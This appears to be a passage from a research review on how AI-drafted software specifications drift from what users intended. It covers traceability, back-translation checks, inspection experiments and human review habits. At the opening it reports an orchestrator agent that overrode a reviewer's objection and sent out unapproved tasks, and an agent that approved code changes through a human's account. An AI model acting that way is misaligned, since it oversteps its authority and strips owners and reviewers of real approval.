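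One episode resembles clause 2 in that the source was real but the agent misread it. The orchestrator had asked the authors whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator treated this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the authors, who later ordered it to reverse the replacement. If the tasks had carried source labels, the orchestrator could have cited a real message from the authors.

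Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a fintech startup where an agent, using the tech lead's account, had given the only approval for 71 of 263 code changes.

If each source label has to quote the exact words the model relied on, ordinary software can check that those words appear in the instruction or file. This would catch invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the clause, such as "before their appointment" cited as the source for 24 hours. A wrong "stated" label probably does the most harm, because it leads the reviewer to think there is nothing to decide. The clinic draft should have only one or two "stated" labels, so the manager could check them all in under a minute.

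### Keeping links current

Links go out of date when the things they connect change. Banerjee and colleagues note that developers often postpone or skip updating them, so links in industrial projects are frequently missing or wrong. Summaries written by agents don't reliably make up for this, because they don't always match the code changes the agents made.

A team can reconstruct the links whenever it needs them, but it has to sort through the false positives each time. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that all such methods work after the fact, however accurate they become, and proposes making the links part of the code's structure instead.

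*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that every source file must belong to a part of the specification. The system rejects any change that adds a file that doesn't. Agents update the specification and the code together, and people review only the changes that affect a component's contract with the rest of the system. This should make forward links much harder to neglect.

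The check would not keep clause 14 out, because the code for cancellations would belong to a clause that requires them. Grabowski's rules also let an agent add a promise before a person has reviewed it, as long as it doesn't break existing promises. The cancellations could therefore already be running when the manager reads about them.

Backward links should take less work to maintain than forward ones, because the manager's sentence stays the same while the code may change every day. Backward links need an update mainly when someone revises a clause or changes their mind. Skipping that update can mislead agents that later use the specification. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with Claude Code and Codex in which agents with an outdated instruction file followed it, rather than the existing code, in 90.1% of their choices. Suppose the manager tells a developer about the two working days and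 the developer corrects only the code. Clause 2 still specifies 24 hours, and an agent that later rebuilds the system from the specification will probably bring the mistake back.

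## Checking a specification against the instruction automatically

A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong. Two kinds of automatic check can find mistakes in the specification that such a proof misses. One tests the specification on examples with known correct answers. In the other, one model restates the specification in plain language and a second model compares the restatement with the instruction. Both work fairly well on short formal specifications, but there is little evidence of how well they work on long plain-language ones. Neither check can find a requirement that is missing from both the examples and the instruction.

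### What a proof leaves open

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order, so a verifier would prove the program correct. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

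Lahiri says a good specification needs to be *sound*, meaning that it does not reject correct results, and *complete*, meaning that it rejects wrong ones. The sorting specification is sound but far from complete. Clause 2 of the clinic draft is neither, because it rejects a reminder sent two working days ahead and accepts one sent 24 hours ahead.

Nobody can try every possible input, so researchers estimate both properties from a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a right output. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every pair. For completeness, they alter the outputs and count how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

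completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

Suppose the test input is [3, 1, 2], with the right output [1, 2, 3]. Here are five altered outputs:

| Altered output | Specification requires order only | Specification requires order and the same items |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 1, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 2, 1] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 3, 7] | Accepts | Rejects |
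| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

The first specification scores 2/5, or 0.4, and the second scores 1. Neither calculation requires the program, so a team can score a specification before anyone writes code. But the scores depend on the quality of the tests. Lahiri points out that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models really make, which is hard to arrange.

### The common elements of two lists

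The specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", comes from Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. One of its two clauses ruled out repeats, and the other was, for every x:

x is in the result ⟹ x is in both lists

One test has the input lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and the right output [4, 5]. The specification accepts that output. It also rejects [6], because 6 is missing from the second list. But it accepts [4] alone and [5] alone, because the clause limits what may be in the result without requiring anything to be there. Its completeness score was 0.6. The repair is to replace the implication with an equivalence:

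x is in the result ⟺ x is in both lists

Now [4] fails, because 5 is in both lists and so has to be in the result.

The order doesn't matter in this task, so [5, 4] is also right. If a tool produced it as an altered output, a perfect specification would score lower for accepting it. This is one reason to report completeness as a fraction instead of a pass or fail.

Ordinary code can't always check a clause that covers every possible x, so Lahiri's tool replaces the program with the fixed output and uses the Dafny verifier to try to prove the clauses for that one case. It counts a failed proof as a rejection. Verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements, but that is less likely here because Dafny has just proved an almost identical statement about the right output.

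The tool could handle 64 of 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. It also found two more "strong" specifications that were too weak. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a large enough number would always satisfy it.

In a few cases the specification was right and the test was wrong. In one test, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A failed check shows only that the specification and the test disagree, so a person still has to work out which one to correct.

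### Tests written to break programs

The altered outputs in Lahiri's tool are simple, such as a list with one item dropped. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic mistakes. It had models write formal specifications for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, where competitors can "hack" each other's programs by finding an input that breaks them. A successful hack yields a wrong output from a competitor's actual program, one that had passed the official tests.

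The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 57.8%. With only the tests that a specification should accept, Codex would have scored 76.6%, so for almost a fifth of the problems its specification accepted everything right but also something wrong. (The paper swaps Lahiri's terms, and calls this a failure of soundness.)

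Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Of its wrong specifications, 187 were for problems with only one correct output for each input, and it wrote correct Python programs for 153 of those problems. When it judged its own specifications by reading them, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### Where the examples come from

Unlike competition problems, the clinic manager's sentence comes without tests. Lahiri's broader proposal, *intent formalization*, is to have models turn informal intent into machine-checkable specifications, in as much detail as the risk justifies. These range from single examples, which take the least effort, through assertions that run with the program and then logical contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs, to special-purpose languages from which software generates the code. Even the kinds that take less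 effort can be useful. Assertions that models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

For the clinic, one example from the manager would reveal the error in clause 2. If an appointment is at 10 a.m. on Monday, the manager wants the text to go out on Thursday, but clause 2 doesn't allow that. A model that writes the example from the original sentence alone will probably give Sunday as the day for the text.

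This is a risk for methods that generate their own tests. The system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) splits a description into atomic requirements and writes tests for each, so a failed test can be traced to a particular requirement. The expected test results come from a reference program, which a model writes if the user has none. If that program and the specification contain the same misreading, the tests would not detect it. Lahiri's TiCoder instead asks the user to approve or reject proposed examples.

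### How claimcheck works

When there are no examples, the only thing left to compare the specification with is the text it came from. The obvious method is to show a model both and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues think this biases the model, because one that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, uses back-translation to separate the reading from the judging:

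1. A first model, the *informalizer*, receives the formal specification and any context needed to read it. It writes a plain-English account of what the specification guarantees, without seeing the original request.
2. A second model, the *judge*, receives the request and the plain-English account, but not the formal specification. It decides whether the two express the same guarantee and names any difference.

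In one case, the request was to remove the front element of an array and return the rest. The formal specification instead defined the result as the items from position 0 up to, but not including, the last. The informalizer correctly described this as all elements except the last, even though the specification contained the method's name, "remove_front". The judge compared that description with the request and reported the conflict.

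The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a plain-language request and a formal specification. The 362 pairs in Dafny came from textbook programs. The other 2,872 came from university mathematics competition problems, with specifications in three languages for computer-checked proofs (1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq).

Benchmarks like this usually create mismatched pairs by damaging correct ones, so a judge could do well just by noticing which specifications look edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 *controls*, in which they rewrote the specification without changing its meaning, for example by adding a double negation or merging two clauses. The Dafny and Lean tools proved each rewrite in those languages equivalent to the original. For the other two languages, the researchers relied on general rules of logic.

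They compared claimcheck with two baselines. In the plain baseline, a single model saw both texts and answered yes or no. The informed baseline also got claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of error. Each score below is the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected, so a judge that always gave the same answer would score 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout.

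| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed baseline | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, if the judge also sees the formal specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The gain over the informed baseline is 4.2 to 6.0 points, and it comes mostly from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the share of good specifications that the judge wrongly disputed fell from about 30% to 13%, but the share of bad ones it missed rose from 4.1% to 11.6%. That is a worse result for someone mainly worried about undetected drift, although people tend to ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck reduced both kinds of error.

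Removing parts of the method gives some evidence about why it works. When the judge compared the request directly with the formal specification, without the restatement, the score was 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than when it saw both the restatement and the specification. Letting the informalizer see the request lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of mismatches the judge caught also fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if the informalizer had started describing what the specification was supposed to mean. Leaving some of the harmless rewrites off the judge's list made almost no difference, so the judge wasn't simply getting the answers from the list.

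The choice of judge mattered more than the method. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, claimcheck raised the score on Lean from 54.7 to 82.2. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, it scored within a point of the informed baseline on every language. Both results come from the weaker version of claimcheck, whose judge also sees the formal specification, so the better version might still help a strong judge a little. But on all four languages, a single informed call to Gemini beat the better version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, so a team with access to a strong model may not need the second step for short specifications.

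The mismatches were also fairly easy. In Isabelle and Rocq, 92% and 83% of them were simply the opposite of the right statement.

### An idea from before language models

People used back-translation to check software designs long before models could. Pavlov, Boyko and Babich (2007), in *First Experience of Using INTSPEI P-Modeling Framework in Software Development Projects*, call it *reverse semantic traceability*. It grew out of experiments in which one team of designers turned an English text into diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs. A second team turned the diagrams back into English, and the restored text was close in meaning to the original.

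Pavlov and colleagues describe software development as a chain of such translations, from requirements to design to code. Teams usually test only the finished program, but they could check each step by asking independent people to reconstruct the original text from the result. Any difference in meaning points to a mistake in that step or an unclear original. Early users also reconstructed descriptions of bugs from the code changes that fixed them. One company reconstructed descriptions of risks from its plans for dealing with them, to see whether the plans addressed the right risks.

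Users reported that projects became 5% to 35% shorter. These figures are weak evidence because the users were enthusiastic adopters, there was no comparison group, and the method's inventors collected the reports. A model can restore a text far faster than a person can, which may be why the idea attracts more interest now.

### Round trips that agree and are still wrong

Other tests of back-translation have had mixed results. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, measured how often a correct translation into formal logic scored higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. A direct judge reached 0.622 and a simple back-translation 0.610. Comparing the texts clause by clause, with information about the surrounding code, raised this to 0.659, which is still not very good. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison,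 Mathesis, in which back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.85 for a direct judge.

Some systems add a third step and turn the restated text into logic again. A solver can then check whether the two formal versions are equivalent, without a judge. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two versions were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

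Disagreement between the two formal versions is a useful warning, but they can agree even when both differ from the instruction. Suppose the manager had asked for reminders in each patient's preferred language, and the first formal version left out that requirement. The restatement and the second formal version would leave it out too, so the solver would report a match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A separate, rather noisy language model judged that about 16% of the rules that passed their check still differed in meaning from the original. A judge that compares the restatement with the instruction, as in claimcheck, might notice the missing language requirement.

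The same caution applies to *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026). All 64 of its safety requirements for a dialysis machine survived translation from formal logic into English and back, as did 135 of 144 for a pain-relief pump on the first attempt. But the model was translating its own formal version, so the result mainly shows that it could do that consistently. Agreement is also easy to get when both sides of a comparison share their information. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), two formal versions of the same clinical trial criteria, both written by one model, agreed only 59.3% of the time. In a setup that gave both sides the same extracted facts, 50 of 52 documents passed immediately.

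A restatement can also hide a mistake by repairing it. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which deals with translated operating manuals, notes that a bad translation can look perfect when translated back because the backward translator recovers the intended meaning. Similarly, if the clinic draft is titled "Appointment reminders", a model restating it might describe an ordinary reminder system even though the draft contains an odd clause.

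### Long specifications in plain language

The claimcheck results apply to specifications of a few lines, and Amster and colleagues say they did not measure longer ones. Extending the results to a document like the clinic draft raises several problems.

The restatement has to be complete. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a model extracted individual requirements from informal documents, and 28 of the 71 true requirements had no match in its list. If the informalizer drops clause 14, the judge can't flag the cancellations. Restating one clause at a time would prevent this but would miss problems that arise from combinations of clauses, such as cancellations at 10 p.m. on a Sunday.

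A more basic problem is that an elaboration is supposed to contain more than the instruction. The judge in claimcheck tests whether two texts express the same guarantee. The manager's seven words and the fourteen clauses don't, and even a perfect draft would fail this test. Pavlov and colleagues had a similar problem because each step in their chain also adds detail, and they advised teams to balance copying the input against adding design decisions. For elaboration, it would make more sense to have the judge make two lists, one of anything in the instruction that the restatement contradicts or leaves out, and one of what the restatement adds. The first should be short enough to act on, but the second would include nearly the whole clinic draft, and somebody would have to read it.

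Plain language also has no fixed meaning, so the informalizer might restate "a reasonable time of day" as "during the day", which sounds fine but is just as vague.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) also includes structured English specifications for real software problems, with a median length of 106 lines and an average of 14.7 acceptance criteria. It audited them for faithfulness using the same procedure as for its formal specifications. The English versions covered more requirements, such as keeping unrelated features working, because a formal version would first have to model those features. But an agent working from an English version has no way to check its result against that specification.

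*ImReq* (2026) rewrites unclear requirements and reports how similar each new version is to the original, in words and in meaning. A high score can't rule out an added "not" or a changed number, according to the paper, so the user has to decide. A low score can also mislead. Hall and Eiers found an average similarity of 0.87 between the original and restated requirements for the pain-relief pump, compared with 0.96 for the dialysis machine, even though the pump's logic was intact after one round of repairs.

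Nobody seems to have run a test like claimcheck's, with planted errors and harmless rewrites, on long plain-language specifications. It would be fairly easy to build one by taking specifications that their owners had approved, changing a number in some and only the wording in others, and counting how many of each the judge flagged. This would measure how well the method finds conflicts with an approved text, which is easier than finding conflicts with a one-line instruction.

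### What the instruction never mentioned

The table shows which checks would probably find the four problems in the clinic draft.

| Problem | Proof that the code meets the draft | Examples from the manager | Restatement compared with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours instead of two working days | No | Yes, if an example includes a sending time | No, because 24 hours ahead is still "before their appointment" |
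| "A reasonable time of day" is too loose | No | Only if an example rules out a text at, say, 7:30 a.m. | No |
| Nothing keeps the medical speciality private | No | Only if an example rules out a text that names it | No |
| Appointments cancelled when patients don't reply | No | Yes, if an example includes a patient who doesn't reply | Probably |

Comparing the draft with the instruction finds only one of the four problems. A better judge wouldn't find the other three, because the draft doesn't conflict with the instruction on them. Examples can find more because they add information, but the manager has to think of them, and a manager who thought of an example about privacy would already have noticed the gap.

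Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe this limit formally. They write U for the set of programs that would satisfy the user and ⟦s⟧ for the set that satisfies the specification s. If s correctly captures a good description, then

⟦s⟧ ⊇ U

Every program the user wants satisfies the specification, but some programs the user doesn't want may satisfy it too. In Lahiri's terms, the specification is sound but may be incomplete. Software can test whether a program satisfies the specification, but only the user can tell whether it is a program they want. For instance, the request "create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it.

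A model's default interpretation can also replace what the user meant without contradicting the wording of the instruction. The researchers wrote a request to copy a file from one path to another, meaning that both paths were on the remote machine. All six models they tested copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one. An automatic judge with the same default would not flag the error.

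Astrogator checks code that language models write for managing computers. It compares the code with a formal version of the user's request, written in a language designed to read like English so that the user can confirm it. It also finds what else the code does or assumes, such as installing an extra program or setting a file's owner, and the user is supposed to confirm these choices too. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, but the researchers did not have users confirm the extra choices and accepted any program that satisfied the formal version.

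## Whether people notice that a specification is wrong

People miss many of the faults in a specification, even when finding them is their only task. In experiments on requirements inspection, teams of three using the best method tested found 38% to 51% of the known faults. Developers who work with AI agents often read only part of a specification, or have another agent read it. Concrete examples appear easier to judge than general clauses, though the best evidence for this is a study of 15 people.

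### What a reader has to do

To reject clause 2 of the clinic draft, the manager has to read "24 hours before the appointment", think of a case where that causes trouble, and compare the outcome with what the clinic needs. A manager who doesn't think of such a case will probably approve the clause, because 24 hours sounds normal for a reminder. Clause 9 takes more imagination, because the manager has to think of an unwanted time that "reasonable" would allow.

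A problem with R10 (the text must not reveal the medical speciality) is even harder to notice, because no clause mentions that requirement. The manager needs a separate list of requirements or a routine for producing one, such as asking who might see each text. Otherwise, the manager has to happen to think of R10 while reading about retries and delivery logs.

### Inspection experiments

In an *inspection*, several reviewers read a document separately, list the faults they find, and then combine their lists, usually at a meeting. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading in an experiment with 48 graduate students, reported in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies, reported in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

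Reviewers worked in teams of three and had two hours to read each specification. One specification described a system for monitoring water levels (24 pages, 42 known faults) and the other a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The researchers didn't plant any faults. All of them were in the original documents or crept in when the researchers adapted the text. The methods were:

- Ad hoc reading, in which reviewers got a list of fault types and searched however they liked.
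- Checklist reading, in which they also got detailed questions taken from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- Scenario reading, in which each reviewer followed a step-by-step procedure for one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found, calculated from the rates for individual teams.

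| Readers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Checklists were the industry standard, but readers did no better with them than with ad hoc reading, and the professionals did worse. This is probably because a checklist question names a concern without explaining how to check it. The clinic manager might well answer yes to "Does the specification protect privacy?" A scenario would tell the manager to write out the text as it would appear on a phone, list everyone who could see the screen, and note what each person would learn. Someone who followed those steps would have a good chance of noticing R10.

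But someone has to think of writing a scenario about privacy. The scenarios in these experiments covered fewer than half of the known faults. Student teams using the scenarios found 57% of the faults in the water-level document, so they must have found some that no scenario covered.

The benefit of scenarios is less certain than the table suggests. Professionals carried out only four inspections per method. Teams that started with scenarios also had to keep using them for the second document, so natural ability may explain part of the difference. The favourable results come from the researchers who developed the scenarios. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, independently repeated the experiment with the original materials and did not reproduce the advantage. They reported difficulty applying those materials in a setting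 with a different culture and different skills.

The evidence that readers miss many faults is stronger, because it holds for every method and both groups. The true detection rates may be even lower, since the researchers counted only the faults they found themselves. Students unexpectedly outperformed professionals, perhaps because the students were taking a course in formal methods and most of each specification was in a formal notation.

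Meetings didn't help teams report more faults overall. At the professionals' meetings, teams found new faults amounting to 5.0% of the total but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of their findings, or that reviewers forgot them. Merging the individual lists without a meeting would have avoided this loss.

These readers had only the document to go on. The clinic manager knows how the clinic works, so the manager should catch the error in clause 2 more easily than a stranger would. But the manager has no training in inspection and probably won't spend two hours on it.

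### How closely developers read agents' drafts

Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people review specifications in practice. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for spec-driven development. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments, and 266 active and popular repositories from SpecMine, their public collection of 470,795 specification files.

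Agents had usually drafted the specifications, so reading the draft was often a person's main chance to catch intent drift. The counts below are based on how the researchers coded each interview.

| Main way of reviewing specifications | Tool users (13) | Tool makers (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 3 | 4 |
| Read them partly or skimmed them | 6 | 1 |
| Left the review mainly to agents | 4 | 1 |
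| Not coded | 0 | 2 |

People who read everything typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and technical leads reviewed specifications together. The workplace may therefore matter as much as personal diligence.

Reading only part of a specification can be sensible. One tool maker said that some parts matter more than others, and a reader would expect to find the intent in the problem statement, main decisions and acceptance criteria. But a detail like "24 hours" could be anywhere. In an estimated 58% of the specifications in the sample, implementation detail takes up a section or more, so readers have to find the behaviour among class names and data structures.

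Length also makes errors harder to notice. The median Spec Kit specification in the sample has 1,286 words, and one feature can come with several other documents. Böckeler found Spec Kit's files repetitive and tedious, and wrote, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files". The tool maker who weighed sections differently had the opposite experience. Reviewing a concise specification replaced reading code and took less mental effort. Both views could be right if the documents differed enough in length.

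Approval steps don't guarantee careful reading. Kiro prompts users for approval between phases and Conductor does so at each phase, while OpenSpec requires no approval. Some interviewees approved every phase after only skimming the document.

In the interviews, eleven participants set or checked acceptance criteria, or had people define or review the tests. Two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that setting acceptance criteria may be a better use of human effort than inspecting code line by line. However, participants with easier projects may have found it easier to write criteria, and people who report no difficulty may still be missing faults.

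### What repository records can't show

The public repositories contain little visible review by people. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person has ever changed a specification. The repositories contain 1,731 inline comments on specifications, 68.5% of them from bots, and 210 of the 266 repositories have none. Most of the human comments were replies in existing threads. People started only 112 threads, in 31 repositories.

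These figures cover only writing and commenting, so they miss colleagues who read a specification carefully and agree with it, and teams that discuss one in a meeting or chat. The sample also excludes private company repositories, and among the people interviewed, team review occurred only in organisational settings.

The single-author figure needs care because about 82% of the files have only one recorded commit (a saved set of changes), so they could hardly have two authors. Among the rest, roughly 9% have more than one author. Even this may be too low, because the histories don't follow a file when it moves. OpenSpec, which accounts for 78% of the files, moves every completed change to an archive, so earlier commits and their authors can disappear from the record. The low number of comments is better evidence that public review is rare, but it doesn't show how many people read a specification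 before the agent started building.

### Judging an example instead of a clause

An example saves the reader from having to think of a case and apply the rule to it. The manager would have to do both to judge "24 hours before the appointment". If the specification instead gives the example "for an appointment at 10 a.m. on Monday, the text goes out at 10 a.m. on Sunday", the manager only has to decide whether that is right, and the word "Sunday" may be enough to prompt an objection.

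*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with TiCoder, which asks users about small examples before showing them code. In one task, the program must check whether a string consists of two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should pass. If the user says no, it discards every candidate program that accepts that string.

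TiCoder prefers examples that divide the candidate programs evenly:

score = size of smaller group / size of larger group

If 50 programs pass an example and 50 fail it, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If 95 pass and 5 fail, the score is about 0.05, and if all 100 pass, it is 0. An example about the clinic's timing would therefore score 0 if every draft used 24 hours, a limitation that ClarifyGPT shares.

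In the user study, 15 people each did three short programming tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, only one of them correct. The first assistant showed all five without tests. The second asked participants to approve or reject two tests and then showed only the programs consistent with their answers. The third gave the inputs for the same two tests and asked participants to supply the right outputs.

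| Measure | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as was the drop in mental load with either kind of test. The differences in time and confidence were not significant. People without tests were wrong more often than right, yet they rated their confidence at 13.5 out of 20, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a specification is correct.

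Approving an answer was also easier than producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list that should start at 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that the participants might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In another task, though, both proposed answers were wrong, and everyone asked to approve or reject them noticed.

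Examples also helped people ask questions. In one task, a participant without tests struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they made up a list of numbers.

The study supports a fairly narrow conclusion, partly because it was small. With about 15 attempts per assistant, 40% is six correct evaluations and 84% is twelve or thirteen. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. The tests removed one or two faulty programs, which left participants fewer to compare, and the researchers had chosen tests that exposed at least one bug. The 84% therefore reflects these advantages as well as the effect of seeing examples. Participants also judged short functions against somebody else's task description, so they didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted.

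Well-chosen examples probably help people review small pieces of behaviour. A long specification would need many of them, and a badly chosen one can hide the problem. For a Thursday appointment, under clause 2 the text goes out on Wednesday, which is also wrong but looks unremarkable. One wrong answer from a user also makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip a question essential.

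### Prototypes

A prototype goes further than an example because people can see or try an early version of the result. The manager would probably object at once to a phone displaying "Your HIV clinic appointment is at 10 a.m.", but nothing would look wrong if the demonstration showed a reminder for a general check-up.

Rules about time are also easy to miss in a prototype. If a demonstration sends the text when somebody presses a button, viewers won't see that the real system would wait until 24 hours before the appointment. They also won't see the automatic cancellation in clause 14 unless somebody leaves a text unanswered and moves the clock forward. Prototypes seem better suited to checking wording and appearance than delays and rare cases.

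A prototype can also be right by accident. Suppose the agent that builds it happens to leave the department name out of the text. The manager approves, but the specification still lacks R10, so a later build may put the name in. Anything the manager relies on in the prototype has to go into the specification.

There is little evidence on whether prototypes help people check AI-written specifications. Some of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. They said that making things helped them find out, but their reports don't separate discovering an existing intent from forming a new one. Lihua Ou's user manual, which Daniel Berry kept correcting through eleven versions, served a similar purpose in written form. Neither case compares people who saw a prototype with people who read only a specification.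 AI agents have made prototypes easy enough to build that such a comparison would be easy to run.

### Ways of presenting a specification

The order and form of a specification can make a mistake easier or harder to notice. Below are four ways a specification might present clause 2.

| Presentation | What the manager sees | Evidence that it helps readers |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults listed first | "You didn't say when to send reminders. The draft uses 24 hours." | No test on readers |
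| Acceptance criteria | "For an appointment at 10 a.m. on Monday, the text goes out at 10 a.m. on Sunday." | An association in 21 interviews; TiCoder's similar tests helped with code |
| Two readings side by side | "Should that text go out on Sunday, or on Thursday, two working days ahead?" | Only indirect, from TiCoder |
| Prototype | A text arriving on a phone | Practitioners' accounts |

TiCoder comes closest to testing the two middle rows. It looks for examples on which candidate programs disagree, but shows one proposed result at a time instead of two readings together. Wen and colleagues had people choose between pictures before a final prompt existed, so their study doesn't show whether people would notice a mistake in a finished prompt.

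A list of defaults can cover decisions for which the model has considered only one answer, whereas putting two readings side by side requires the model to think of the second one. The model must still recognise that it made a choice in order to list it. In the earlier test of a Claude Code plugin, the researchers counted the decisions the agent disclosed, but not the mistakes users corrected after reading them.

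None of the four reliably reveals R10. A list of defaults would include it only if the model treated the content of the text as an open decision, for example by writing "The draft doesn't restrict what the text may mention." That line would be useful, but a model could write similar lines about hundreds of other things, and a long enough list would be as tedious to read as the specification.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show what the software should do before explaining how to build it, and mark any changes to the acceptance criteria. This advice is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and nobody seems to have directly compared these ways of presenting a specification. Researchers could adapt the inspection experiments by giving people specifications of their own ideas with a few requirements changed or missing, varying the presentation, and counting how many problems each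 group finds.

### Leaving the review to another model

Four of the 13 tool users relied mainly on agents for reviews. Interviewees, for example, had other models criticize a draft, asked a model to find gaps, or asked it whether a set of concerns had been addressed.

There is a good case for having a model check the specification, because it can read every clause after each change at little cost. It would probably flag "a reasonable time of day" as vague, and it might flag R10 as a medical privacy problem. When trained people miss half of the faults, even a far from perfect extra reader is useful. Assigning each of several agents one class of fault may also help, though the evidence for this comes from inspection experiments with human readers.

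The main objection is that the second model doesn't know what the manager wants either, so it may well approve the 24 hours. A favourable review could also make the manager read less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues argue that delegating the review removes the only point where a person decides what the system should do. They cite research in which people relied on AI less when they had to do something before accepting its output, and they count reading the specification as such a step.

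This objection is much weaker if the second model asks questions instead of approving the draft. For the clinic draft, it could ask whether weekends count towards the notice period, how early and how late texts can be sent, whether a text may name the department, and what should happen when a patient doesn't reply. The manager could answer all four questions in a couple of minutes without reading the fourteen clauses, and each answer would correct something in the draft.

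## When reading a draft changes what the person wants

Scoring a specification against a hidden list of requirements assumes that the person wanted everything on the list before the model wrote anything. People have some firm preferences in advance, but they form others while reading the draft and accept some things mainly because the draft proposes them. The same draft can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on whether someone asks the person what they want before or after they read it.

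### Preferences that form during a choice

Psychologists have known for decades that how a question is asked can change the answer. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but then put a higher price on the unlikely one. Paul Slovic discussed such reversals in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) and argued that people often form a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already hold.

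This probably applies to some of the clinic manager's requirements more than others. The manager would surely object to a text that reveals an HIV appointment (R10), however the question was worded. But until somebody asks, the manager may have no preference about smaller details, such as how to handle two appointments on one day. A hidden list that specifies such a detail records a preference that didn't exist when the manager typed the instruction.

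### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people's standards change as they judged a model's work. They recruited nine practitioners who built products with language models and gave them a tool for writing automatic checks on model outputs. In the assigned task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and settle on a set of checks while thinking aloud.

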